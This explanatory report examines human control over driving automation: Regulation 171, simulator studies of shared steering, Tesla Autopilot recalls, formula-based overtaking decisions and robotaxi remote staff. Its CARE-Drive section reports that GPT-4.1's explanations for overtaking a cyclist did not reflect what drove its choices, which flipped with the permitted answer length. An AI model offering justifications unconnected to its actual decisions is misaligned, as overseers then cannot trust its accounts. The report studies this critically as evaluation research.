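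The regulation uses "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. A digital map can reliably show whether a car is on a motorway, but worn lane markings or low sun are harder to recognise, and the sensors may be least reliable in the conditions they are supposed to detect. The manufacturer must list any limits that the system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that the system is safe despite them. In practice, the driver has to compensate for many of these limits.

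The car's mistakes must also be small enough for the driver to correct. Regulation 171 requires the system's actions, including those caused by failures, to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. One way to achieve this is to limit how hard the system can steer. For lane keeping in passenger cars, the regulation caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s² and its rate of increase, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³.

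Suppose a fault makes a car that is driving straight steer towards the next lane as hard as these two figures allow. The car moves 0.8 metres sideways in the first second and 2.2 metres within 1.5 seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about a second. A driver who is already holding the wheel may correct the steering in time, but one with her hands in her lap probably won't, so a hands-off system needs tighter limits or a better way to detect its own faults.

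### What is the car doing now?

*Mode confusion* occurs when a driver is mistaken about which functions are working. Under Regulation 171, a system can be switched on but in stand-by, and therefore not steering, either because it is ready but idle or because the conditions are unsuitable. A driver who remembers pressing the button may let go of the wheel, wrongly believing that the system is steering.

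The regulation has several rules meant to prevent this. The car must notify the driver when it goes into stand-by. If one function fails and others continue, it must show which ones still work. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not change to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) summarises a workshop where eleven experts from research, industry and government agreed that drivers sometimes do not know which mode their car is in. This is informed opinion, and the workshop did not measure how often it happens. Calvert and colleagues describe a more extreme case from aviation, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots did not know that the aircraft had a new automatic control system, which contributed to the crashes.

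A display can also show what the car is about to do. Before a lane change that needs the driver's confirmation, Regulation 171 requires a specific visual signal and enough time for her to respond. This helps when the software has a plan she can reject, but it is less useful when the system fails without warning. If the car has not detected a motorcyclist, he will be missing from the screen, but to notice this she would have to compare the screen with the road, and she cannot watch both at once.

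### Names and lessons

A driver's expectations of a system begin with its name. CBT News' *NHTSA to investigate Tesla Autopilot recall over persistent safety issues* reports the regulator's concern that "Autopilot" may mislead owners about what the car can do. Tesla's more advanced product is called Full Self-Driving, although it too is a Level 2 system. The introduction to Regulation 171 says that manufacturers should not advertise with terms that national authorities consider misleading, so each country decides which terms those are.

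Drivers cannot learn from a modest system name what the sensors miss, so manufacturers must also provide educational material. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

Training can help, at least for a while. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shaw and others in which drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to return their full attention to driving as those with specific training. In the Volvo experiments, however, drivers who took a class crashed about as often as those who only read a manual. The two studies measured different things, and a driver may learn to put her phone away promptly when the car alerts her but still wait too long to act when there is no alert.

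Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for new owners. They also describe a General Motors patent application for a system that trains people as they drive, recommending actions and adjusting to their skill. A course at the point of sale would miss anyone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand, and a software update may change the limits the driver has learned. The experts at the workshop therefore proposed assessing drivers repeatedly.

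### Two ways to share a steering wheel

With *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and each senses the other's force through the wheel. The driver stays physically involved and can feel from a pull to the left that the car is about to move left. With *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation drives until the driver intervenes, then hands over control.

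George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 sat in a fixed simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. Their car drove along a two-lane rural road at a constant 50 km/h, and they had no control over the accelerator or brake. They had to overtake slower traffic without hitting oncoming vehicles.

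After practising, each participant completed one manual drive and eight automated drives, four with each type of control, in random order. Every automated drive contained a silent failure. The automation followed a recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist, and the car would hit him unless the driver steered away. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

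Under traded control, the automation gave the driver full control of the steering once she applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. On an ordinary wheel, that is about the pull of a 110-gram weight hung from the rim. The automation gradually took over again after her torque had stayed below this threshold for a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied torque throughout.

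George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour and confirmed four:

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Confirmed |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | Confirmed |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Confirmed |
| Conflict between driver and automation | Lower | No clear difference |
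| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Higher | No clear difference |

*Time to collision* is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and course, so a longer time means a wider safety margin. It is the fairest comparison here because the researchers measured it the same way for both types of control. Their measures of reaction time and takeovers differed between the two. Under shared control, a response began when driver and automation pushed against each other, and under traded control, it began when authority passed to the driver. This difference in definitions may account for part of the large difference in reaction time, 1.33 standard deviations.

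The difference in time to collision was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This would not be significant under a strict correction for eight comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. The result favours shared control but needs to be replicated.

### Why feeling in control is a poor test

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Five drew on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under meaningful human control, and the other two concerned safety and trust. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between these ratings and what the drivers did.

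The results supported one prediction. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. This link (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for 15 tests. The results did not support thirteen other predictions. For instance, more takeovers were not associated with a stronger feeling of responsibility.

Contrary to what George and colleagues expected, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which makes drivers feel more in charge. They think it unlikely that a strong feeling of control made drivers complacent, because shared control produced both higher ratings for control and faster reactions.

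The argument against complacency as an explanation is not decisive, because the statistical model already accounted for the type of control. For example, ratings of felt control might rise from 7 to 8 under shared control as reactions slow from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, and from 5 to 6 under traded control as reactions slow from 1.4 to 1.8 seconds. Shared control would then have higher ratings and faster reactions than traded control, but complacency could still explain why higher ratings go with slower reactions within each condition.

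Under either explanation, an evaluator who relied on the ratings would sometimes give a better mark to the driver who had less time to avoid the motorcyclist.

Drivers' ratings of how well the automation understood them are also unreliable evidence. The automation followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone, but some drivers felt understood because the wheel resisted them less. George and colleagues point out that designers could produce this feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car responsive to the driver. A car can therefore score high on a questionnaire and completely fail the tracking condition.

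Participants felt fairly responsible under both types of control. The researchers had told them that they needed to intervene, and they seem to have accepted that duty. A driver who accepts it may blame herself for a failure she had no fair chance to correct.

The drivers' comments were more useful for design. Some drivers found traded control invasive, or needed time to readjust after an abrupt takeover. Others said shared control sometimes forced them into a move, which made them feel less responsible. George and colleagues recommend steering that is easy to override, clear signals of what the automation is about to do, and a clear division of authority. These aims are sensible, but two researchers who coded the comments independently agreed on only 38 of 57 factors before they discussed the rest.

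The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The participants were young and came from the university community. They could not brake, and there was no risk of anyone getting hurt. Both types of control were simple versions without features such as takeover requests. The driver was always right about the motorcyclist, so the results cannot show what happens when a driver overrides automation that has detected something the driver missed.

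The frequency of failures matters most for supervision on real roads. Participants met eight failures in about 14 minutes and knew that failures could occur. The experiment therefore shows how people correct a car they distrust, but not whether shared steering would keep a driver alert through months without a failure.

### Correcting a car after it is sold

Some design faults appear only once thousands of people use a car. The Operational Process Design diagram by Calvert and colleagues shows two ways to correct them. In *implicit proximal updating*, the driver or the automated system learns on the road, for example to keep a longer distance after a near miss. In *explicit distal updating*, someone outside the car makes a deliberate change, for example when a manufacturer sends new software or a regulator requires driver training.

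The diagram also shows how experience gets back to those people. Crashes and near misses may reach the manufacturer directly, or they may first cause public concern, which prompts a regulator to act. Designers should make the reasons built into the software match human reasons, plus a buffer $b$ for any mismatch:

$$\text{Reasons}_{\text{system}} \rightarrow \text{Reasons}_{\text{human}} + b$$

This is a design principle and can't be solved like an equation. The buffer might be extra time for a handover, or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre.

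Tesla originally blocked games on the central screen while the car was moving. At the end of 2020 it lifted the block, but said that only passengers were allowed to play. Nothing stopped drivers from playing when they were supposed to be supervising the automation, and some reportedly did. After media criticism, NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2021 into more than half a million cars. Within about a week, Tesla released an update that locked the games whenever the car moved.

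In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and websites while moving. It reported the problem to NHTSA and recalled the cars.

A software update can easily correct a fault that software can block. With the games blocked, the driver may still be bored, and she still has her phone. Updates can also introduce faults, since Tesla had made the games available to drivers by changing the rules for its own screen. Regulation 171 gives the software relevant to a car's approval an identification number, so authorities can tell which version they approved.

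### Did the Autopilot recall work?

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the investigation included analysing crashes and assessing how well the technology kept drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla wrote in the filing, as quoted by NHTSA, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

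The remedy was another software update. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the update added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, the steering function, and when they used it away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Tesla did not block Autosteer away from those highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

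By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether drivers behaved differently afterwards.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how far those cars had driven on Autopilot, or how often they crashed before the update. The agency's own test is more informative. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, so at least that part of the remedy seems not to have helped with drivers who hide their faces from the camera.

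NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that a member of Congress had called on the agency to act on the misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. According to the Turkish news report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, the member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that NBC News had found and that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked whether the agency had assessed the safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats.

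The videos suggest that some people can sleep while the car keeps driving, but they don't establish how common this is, and some may be staged. Tesla says that both products require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

Two other US investigations concern what Full Self-Driving itself does. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations and several crashes. The other, which NHTSA widened to 3.2 million cars in March 2026, is about whether the system fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver about it. If the warning doesn't come, a driver who relies on it may not realise she needs to watch more closely.

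*Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency closed its inquiry into a feature for moving a parked Tesla by remote control, after finding only low-speed incidents and judging Tesla's updates sufficient. Such a feature is easier to fix than the attention habits of millions of drivers.

### Hands-off driving spreads

The original Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but the rules have since moved towards hands-off driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the countries that apply the regulation adopted a second series of amendments that month. The proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers cars that start manoeuvres by themselves away from motorways, or while they are not asking the driver to hold the wheel, and it strengthens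 driver monitoring. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as under review in April, would permit hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

At a UN working party in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before extending them. Norway's representative asked a similar question and warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

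The IIHS is more cautious about lane changes and wants the driver to start or confirm every one. Drivers seem to agree. In the survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, they overwhelmingly preferred to trigger lane changes themselves, and more of them chose hands-on than hands-off features. They were also largely willing to accept monitoring. Survey answers may not match what people buy, but these answers give manufacturers little reason to assume that customers would reject a stricter system.

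Haptic shared control also cannot work while the driver's hands are off the wheel, because she cannot feel or correct its forces. The car then depends more on the gaze camera.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* describes partial automation as a convenience feature and says there is no evidence that it makes driving safer. It adds that partial automation can create new risks by letting the driver's attention wander. The effect on safety is hard to measure, so the lack of evidence does not rule out a benefit.

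People use these systems mostly on roads that are already safe, which can make the systems look safer than they are. Suppose drivers have one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four in towns, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5. If they use the automation only on motorways, and it has no effect on crashes, they will still have one crash per million kilometres with it on. A manufacturer that compared this with the overall average could claim a 60% reduction.

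Comparing different cars is not much easier. Regulation 171 requires a car with a Level 2 system to also have automatic emergency braking, which can prevent crashes whether or not the car is steering itself. Researchers would have to separate the effects of the two systems and compare cars used on similar roads, in similar weather and by similar drivers.

Better records would help. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. It counts a collision as safety-critical if the system was switched on and either someone needed medical attention or an airbag inflated. "Switched on" includes stand-by, so the count should include some crashes in which the automation stopped steering moments before the impact. To calculate crash rates, researchers would also need to know how far people drove with the system active and on which roads.

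## Can a vehicle follow human reasons when no human is steering?

A supervising driver can make up for a car that ignores something important. If nobody is supervising, the software has to respond to people's reasons by itself, so engineers must turn those reasons into something it can calculate. Researchers at Delft have studied this problem mainly through one everyday case, in which a car catches up with a slow cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid center line and an empty oncoming lane. The car can stay behind, which is legal but delays the passenger and keeps a vehicle close behind the cyclist, or it can cross the line and pass. In the video that inspired the case, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind.

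### Control as an equation

An early version of the case had no solid line. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, describe a Level 4 car that has to decide when to pass a cyclist on a city street. They express meaningful human control as a single number:

$$\text{MHC} = \text{Tracking} + \text{Tracing} = (R_{\text{safe}} + R_{\text{dur}}) + K \times C$$

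$R_{\text{safe}}$ is the degree to which the car satisfies people's wish to avoid crashes and not to frighten anyone. $R_{\text{dur}}$ is the degree to which it satisfies the driver's wish for a short journey. $K$ stands for the knowledge of the driver or vehicle, and $C$ for their capacity to carry out the manoeuvre. The two reasons have their own formulas:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{b}\left[\log\frac{a_1 w_{\text{cyc}}}{v} + \log\frac{a_2 w_{\text{line}}}{v}\right] \qquad R_{\text{dur}} = \frac{c_1}{\sqrt[c]{T}} + (1-c_1)\,\frac{v_0 - |v - v_0|}{v_0}$$

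Here $w_{\text{cyc}}$ is the sideways gap to the cyclist, $w_{\text{line}}$ the distance to the centre line, $v$ the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's preferred speed, and $T$ the time it takes to get past. The other letters are tuning constants. $R_{\text{safe}}$ stays between 0 and 1. It rises with more room and falls with speed, while $R_{\text{dur}}$ falls the longer the car is stuck.

Knowledge starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity drops with the share of earlier overtakes that went wrong. The car pulls out when

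$$2 \times K \times C \times R_{\text{safe}} > R_{\text{dur}}$$

where the 2 only balances the scales. Suppose $K \times C$ is 0.5. If $R_{\text{dur}}$ is still 0.8, the car needs a safety score above 0.8 to go. Once waiting has pushed $R_{\text{dur}}$ down to 0.4, a safety score just above 0.4 is enough. The car therefore accepts a riskier overtake the longer it has waited, as many people do, but few cyclists would call that a reason worth tracking.

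In the simulation, the car met a weaving cyclist 200 times. The cyclist rode at 4 m/s (14 km/h), and the car's preferred speed was 12 m/s (43 km/h). The car could not break off an overtake once it had begun. If the cyclist drifted into its path, the model recorded a "bad experience" and the car aimed for a slightly wider gap next time. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and the value of MHC rose. But in each bad experience the gap had shrunk to zero, which on a real street would be a collision unless the car reacted.

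The printed safety formula also does not fit these results. With the published settings ($a_1 = a_2 = 1$, 12 m/s, and 1.2 metres of free width), both logarithms are negative, so $R_{\text{safe}}$ is always zero and the car would never pull out. Distances in centimetres would give sensible values, so the error may only be in the units.

Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that many of their choices are arbitrary, and say there is no evidence for or against adding tracking to tracing. But adding them means that a car with excellent tracking could score well with almost no tracing, although the theory requires both. They multiply knowledge by capacity because one is useless without the other, and the same argument seems to apply to tracking and tracing. They also assume that people know their responsibilities, so the tracing term mostly measures how much practice the car has had.

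Calvert and Mecacci also left out law, social norms and values, which they found too complex to include, so a solid line on the road would make no difference in this model.

### An alarm for neglected reasons

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) also considered the law. They identified three people affected by the overtake, assigned each a reason, and wrote a formula that scores how well the car serves that reason, from 0 to 1.

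| Person | Reason | Score is 1 as long as the car | Score then falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road policymaker | Obeying the rules | Stays on its own side | Distance over the line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | Keeps more than 8 m away | Closeness, and time beyond 5 s at close range |
| Driver | Arriving quickly | Has spent under 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist | Each further second |

The scores fall exponentially. For instance, the driver's score after $t$ seconds close behind the cyclist is $e^{-0.2(t-10)}$ for $t > 10$. The software checks all three scores continuously. If any drops below 0.7, the software reruns the route planner, which may penalize the forbidden lane less than before.

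Without this supervision, the simulated car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then the driver's score had fallen to zero, and the cyclist's had also dropped. With supervision, the driver's score triggered the alarm after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, moved back into its own lane, and arrived after 18 seconds.

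This software can reject a plan, but it does not establish that the next plan is better. During the overtake, the cyclist's and the policymaker's scores both dipped. Suryana and colleagues say that the alarm does not settle conflicts between reasons, and they leave the choice among alternatives to later work. They also note that a low threshold lets the car neglect someone for longer, while a high one makes it keep replanning.

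### Choosing between manoeuvres

Making that choice is the purpose of a companion paper. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score several candidate trajectories (planned paths with a position for every moment) and pick the highest. With one reason per person, the score of a trajectory is

$$S = B \times \sum_i w_i F_i$$

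where $F_i$ is person $i$'s score averaged over the whole manoeuvre and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The factor $B$ is 1 if everyone has equal weight, shrinks as the weights become more unequal, and reaches 0 if anyone's weight is zero.

In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. At equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. At some weightings, a slight change switched the choice.

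A smaller example with invented scores shows how this happens:

| Option | Legality | Cyclist's safety | Passenger's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Close pass, slightly over the line | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Wide pass, well over the line | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives these totals (leaving out $B$):

| Weights (legality / cyclist / time) | Stay behind | Close pass | Wide pass | Choice |
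|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Wide pass |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.58 | Stay behind |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.78 | Wide pass |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Close pass |
| 42 / 29 / 29 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | Close pass |

The last row shows an awkward result when someone starts from equal weights and makes the law count slightly more. The car squeezes past the cyclist, because a close pass intrudes less on the other lane. It stays behind only when the weight on legality reaches about 45%.

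A veto avoids this. If the software first discards every option with a cyclist's score below 0.5, it cannot choose the close pass, whatever the weights. A similar limit on legality would also rule out the wide pass. Weights let a large gain for one person offset a loss to another, and a veto limits how large that loss can be.

The factor $B$ is meant to protect people from being ignored, but it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every option's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Giving a cyclist a weight of 1% makes every total small but leaves the cyclist with almost no influence on which manoeuvre scores highest.

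### What experts would have the car do

The formulas require reasons as inputs. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), the Delft team interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The team drew 13 kinds of reason from their answers, including safety, regulatory compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness, environmental responsibility and adaptation to local customs.

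The experts also watched the cyclist video and were given a scenario in which the passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and a double solid line forbids crossing. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected the person in the car to lose patience, take over and pass the cyclist.

At least six experts said the car *should* overtake the cyclist. They argued that a long queue behind a cyclist also creates risks, that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them, and that people would lose trust in a vehicle that was too cautious. Only one expert, the sole specialist in the legal side of automated driving, said the car should stay behind.

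Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or environmental goals, the car should do what is practical, provided safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and departures from it must be tightly limited and justified.

The results support breaking the rule less strongly than they appear to. The experts were asked what would happen next, so the views on what ought to happen came only from those who volunteered them. No one in the sample spoke as a cyclist, and the researchers suggest adding regulators, insurers and urban planners. A road authority may also know about something the car hasn't detected, such as a concealed entrance further on, and the line may be the authority's only way to tell drivers about it.

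A neater solution is for the legislature to write the exception into the rule, so that the car can pass a cyclist without anyone having programmed it to break the law. One expert said that in the UK, for example, it is legal to overtake a cyclist who is riding at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

The interviews also reveal a problem with the formulas. Some experts gave safety as a reason to stay behind, and others gave it as a reason to pass. An engineer who turns "safety" into a distance and a number of seconds has therefore taken a side in that disagreement.

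### When nobody has written the reasons down

Many newer driving systems learn from large amounts of data to turn camera images into driving decisions, so they have no list of reasons to inspect. Some use a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so it can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it. The explanation may sound sensible even if it had nothing to do with the decision.

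Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, test such models by examining their decisions. They show a model the cyclist scene, with speeds and distances in the text, and ask it to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Then they repeat the question with an added policy that contains all 13 kinds of reason from the interviews. The policy always puts avoiding physical harm first and weighs the other reasons against each other. If the model tracks reasons, its decisions should change.

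They tried three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 30 runs for each combination. The car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds, and the road was otherwise empty. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
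| Reasons, and compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model crossed the line without being given reasons, but with them the largest model did so in up to 30 of 30 runs, as the experts had preferred. The effect is clear, but a policy of weighing legality against comfort and efficiency practically permits crossing. Suryana and colleagues always supplied the 13 reasons together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. They also chose the instructions for the next stage partly because these produced the experts' answer, which they acknowledge may have influenced the results.

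The next stage was a harder test. The researchers kept the reasons in place, put an oncoming vehicle in the scene, and varied the circumstances. A statistical model of GPT-4.1's answers starts from a 12% chance of overtaking when the oncoming vehicle is 1.7 seconds from a collision. Changing one circumstance at a time gives these predictions:

| Change | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
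| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away | 74% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 35% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 6% |
| Car has followed for 24 s, not 12 s | 12% |
| Model must keep its explanation short | 0.2% |

More room made the model more likely to overtake, as it should if the car tracks safety. The time already spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect, although both the driver's and the cyclist's patience depend on it. A hurried passenger made overtaking less likely, which surprised the researchers. Being late is a poor reason to pull out in front of oncoming traffic, but it is hard to see why it should make the car more cautious than it would otherwise be.

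The effect of explanation length is much worse for the model. Whether it may write a paragraph or a page is no reason for or against passing a cyclist, yet this had the largest effect of all. In a separate check with 30 runs per scene, the same model under the same policy overtook this often:

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away | 93% | 0% |
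| Vehicle waiting behind | 40% | 3% |

In the first column, the model overtook more often when a vehicle was coming towards it than when the road was empty. Suryana and colleagues call its responsiveness "selective and uneven", which seems too favourable because the model gives opposite answers depending on how long its response is allowed to be.

The explanations would not have revealed any of this. The researchers checked 360 of them, and every one mentioned that crossing the line is illegal, whether or not the model then chose to cross, so that consideration cannot account for the differences between the decisions. *CARE-Drive* also cites earlier studies which found that language models can justify an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. Training a driving model on explanations does not necessarily help, because people usually write them after watching a video of what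 a driver did. The model may learn to explain well and drive well separately.

The paper's abstract refers to whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but its discussion section disclaims causal conclusions. The researchers changed the instructions and kept the scene the same, so adding the policy did cause the decisions to change. This doesn't establish that the model weighed those reasons the way its explanation describes.

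GPT-4.1 was not the newest model at the time. The researchers left out GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, so the percentages are weak evidence about later models, though the test can be run on any of them.

### Who sets the weights?

Somebody has to set the weights in the formulas, which determine how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's time. Suryana and colleagues do not say what the weights should be or whether they should change with the situation, and they call for research on both. A manufacturer that set the weights itself would have a motive to favour the passenger, who is its customer.

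They offer a partial answer. Because the weights are explicit, an approval authority could check how a car ranks its options without seeing the company's source code. They also suggest working backwards from the manoeuvre a car chose to the weights that would explain it. But in the invented example, a close pass could come from a car that puts 60% of the weight on the passenger's time or from one that puts 42% on the law. An investigator would need many decisions in different situations to tell them apart.

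The experts' guidelines suggest that, if safety is not negotiable, public authorities should set a limit that rules out unsafe options, and the weights should only decide between those that remain. Someone would still have to choose the limit, but a regulator can debate a minimum passing distance in public more easily than a weight of 0.29.

### Does a good score mean that the car responds to reasons?

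A car can get a high score for a reason it is not following. With the published constants, the policymaker's score in the supervision framework stays above 0.7 until the car is 1.8 metres over the line. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car driving in the middle of the oncoming lane would score 0.705 and not set off the alarm. Suryana and colleagues concede that a police officer may see compliance as either yes or no.

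The cyclist's score has a similar weakness. Its safety part starts to fall at 8 metres and has almost levelled out by the time the car is alongside, so passing at half a metre gives about 0.22 and at one and a half metres about 0.27. The trajectory scorer then averages over the whole manoeuvre, so even a full second at zero lowers the average by only 0.05 if the manoeuvre lasts 20 seconds. This may be part of why the small-gap overtake ranked first, a result that reflects the formula more than what cyclists want.

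Better formulas would correct these faults, but the software would still respond to distances and times, which only stand in for reasons. If the cyclist waves the car past, or an ambulance comes up behind, the scores stay the same even though the reasons have changed.

Defenders of the method can answer that people chose the distances and times for a reason and can revise them when they learn more. The car's behaviour then varies with human reasons through its designers' choices, and the tracking condition does not require the car to understand those reasons. This answer is convincing for situations the designers anticipated, but in other situations the car cannot respond to a reason that nobody built in. Suryana and colleagues recommend asking people whether they feel that a car takes their reasons into account. As with the Tesla drivers, their feelings would be a useful warning sign but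 not proof that it does or does not.

### From the simulator to the road

Computing time is a minor problem for the formulas, because the supervision software only calculates three scores at each step and calls on the planner when one of them drops too low. Suryana and colleagues present this as its advantage over methods that constantly evaluate every possible policy. But if a score drops too late, the car can already be too close to the cyclist, or moving too fast, for a good alternative to exist.

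The language model is far too slow for most driving. GPT-4.1 took about 4 to 6 seconds to give a short answer and 17 to 20 seconds to give a long one. In the scene with the oncoming vehicle, it took almost 20 seconds to recommend an overtake when it had only 8.5 seconds.

Suryana and colleagues nevertheless connected the model to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They asked for short explanations, asked every question twice, and had the car follow the cyclist while it waited for an answer. The car passed when the road was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming. This works because a car behind a cyclist has time to wait. If a child ran into the road, the car would need a conventional system that brakes before the model answers.

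All these results come from simulations, most of them with one car and one cyclist, and the software received exact distances that a real car would have to estimate from sensors. An error of half a metre in the cyclist's position matters much more when the car is passing than when it is following. Road tests could begin with people driving while the software only records which manoeuvre it would have chosen. Researchers could then compare those choices with what the drivers did and ask the cyclists how it felt to be passed.

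## What human control remains over a driverless fleet?

Software that follows its designers' written reasons will sometimes encounter situations they did not foresee. A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to handle these situations, so operators employ remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. How much control these staff have depends on their job. Some respond to the software's requests for guidance, some can drive the car remotely, and some decide whether the fleet runs at all.

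### Who can stop the car?

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company), Amazon's Zoox, Tesla, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility sent letters of their own. The letters mostly concern remote staff, but some robotaxis also carry a safety monitor, so there are four jobs to keep apart:

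| Job | What the person sees | What the person may decide | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Views from the car's outside cameras and sensors, often with its proposed plan | Answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path | Can refuse a plan, but has no brake pedal |
| Remote driving | Video from the car | Steering and speed | The car itself, after a short delay |
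| Fleet monitoring | The state of many cars and the queue of requests | How many cars run, where, and with how many staff | New trips, but not a collision seconds away |
| On-board safety monitor | The road itself | When to intervene | The car at once, if she has the controls and is paying attention |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely on public roads. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The remote driver can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's closest equivalent lets a specially trained agent prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used this tool outside training.

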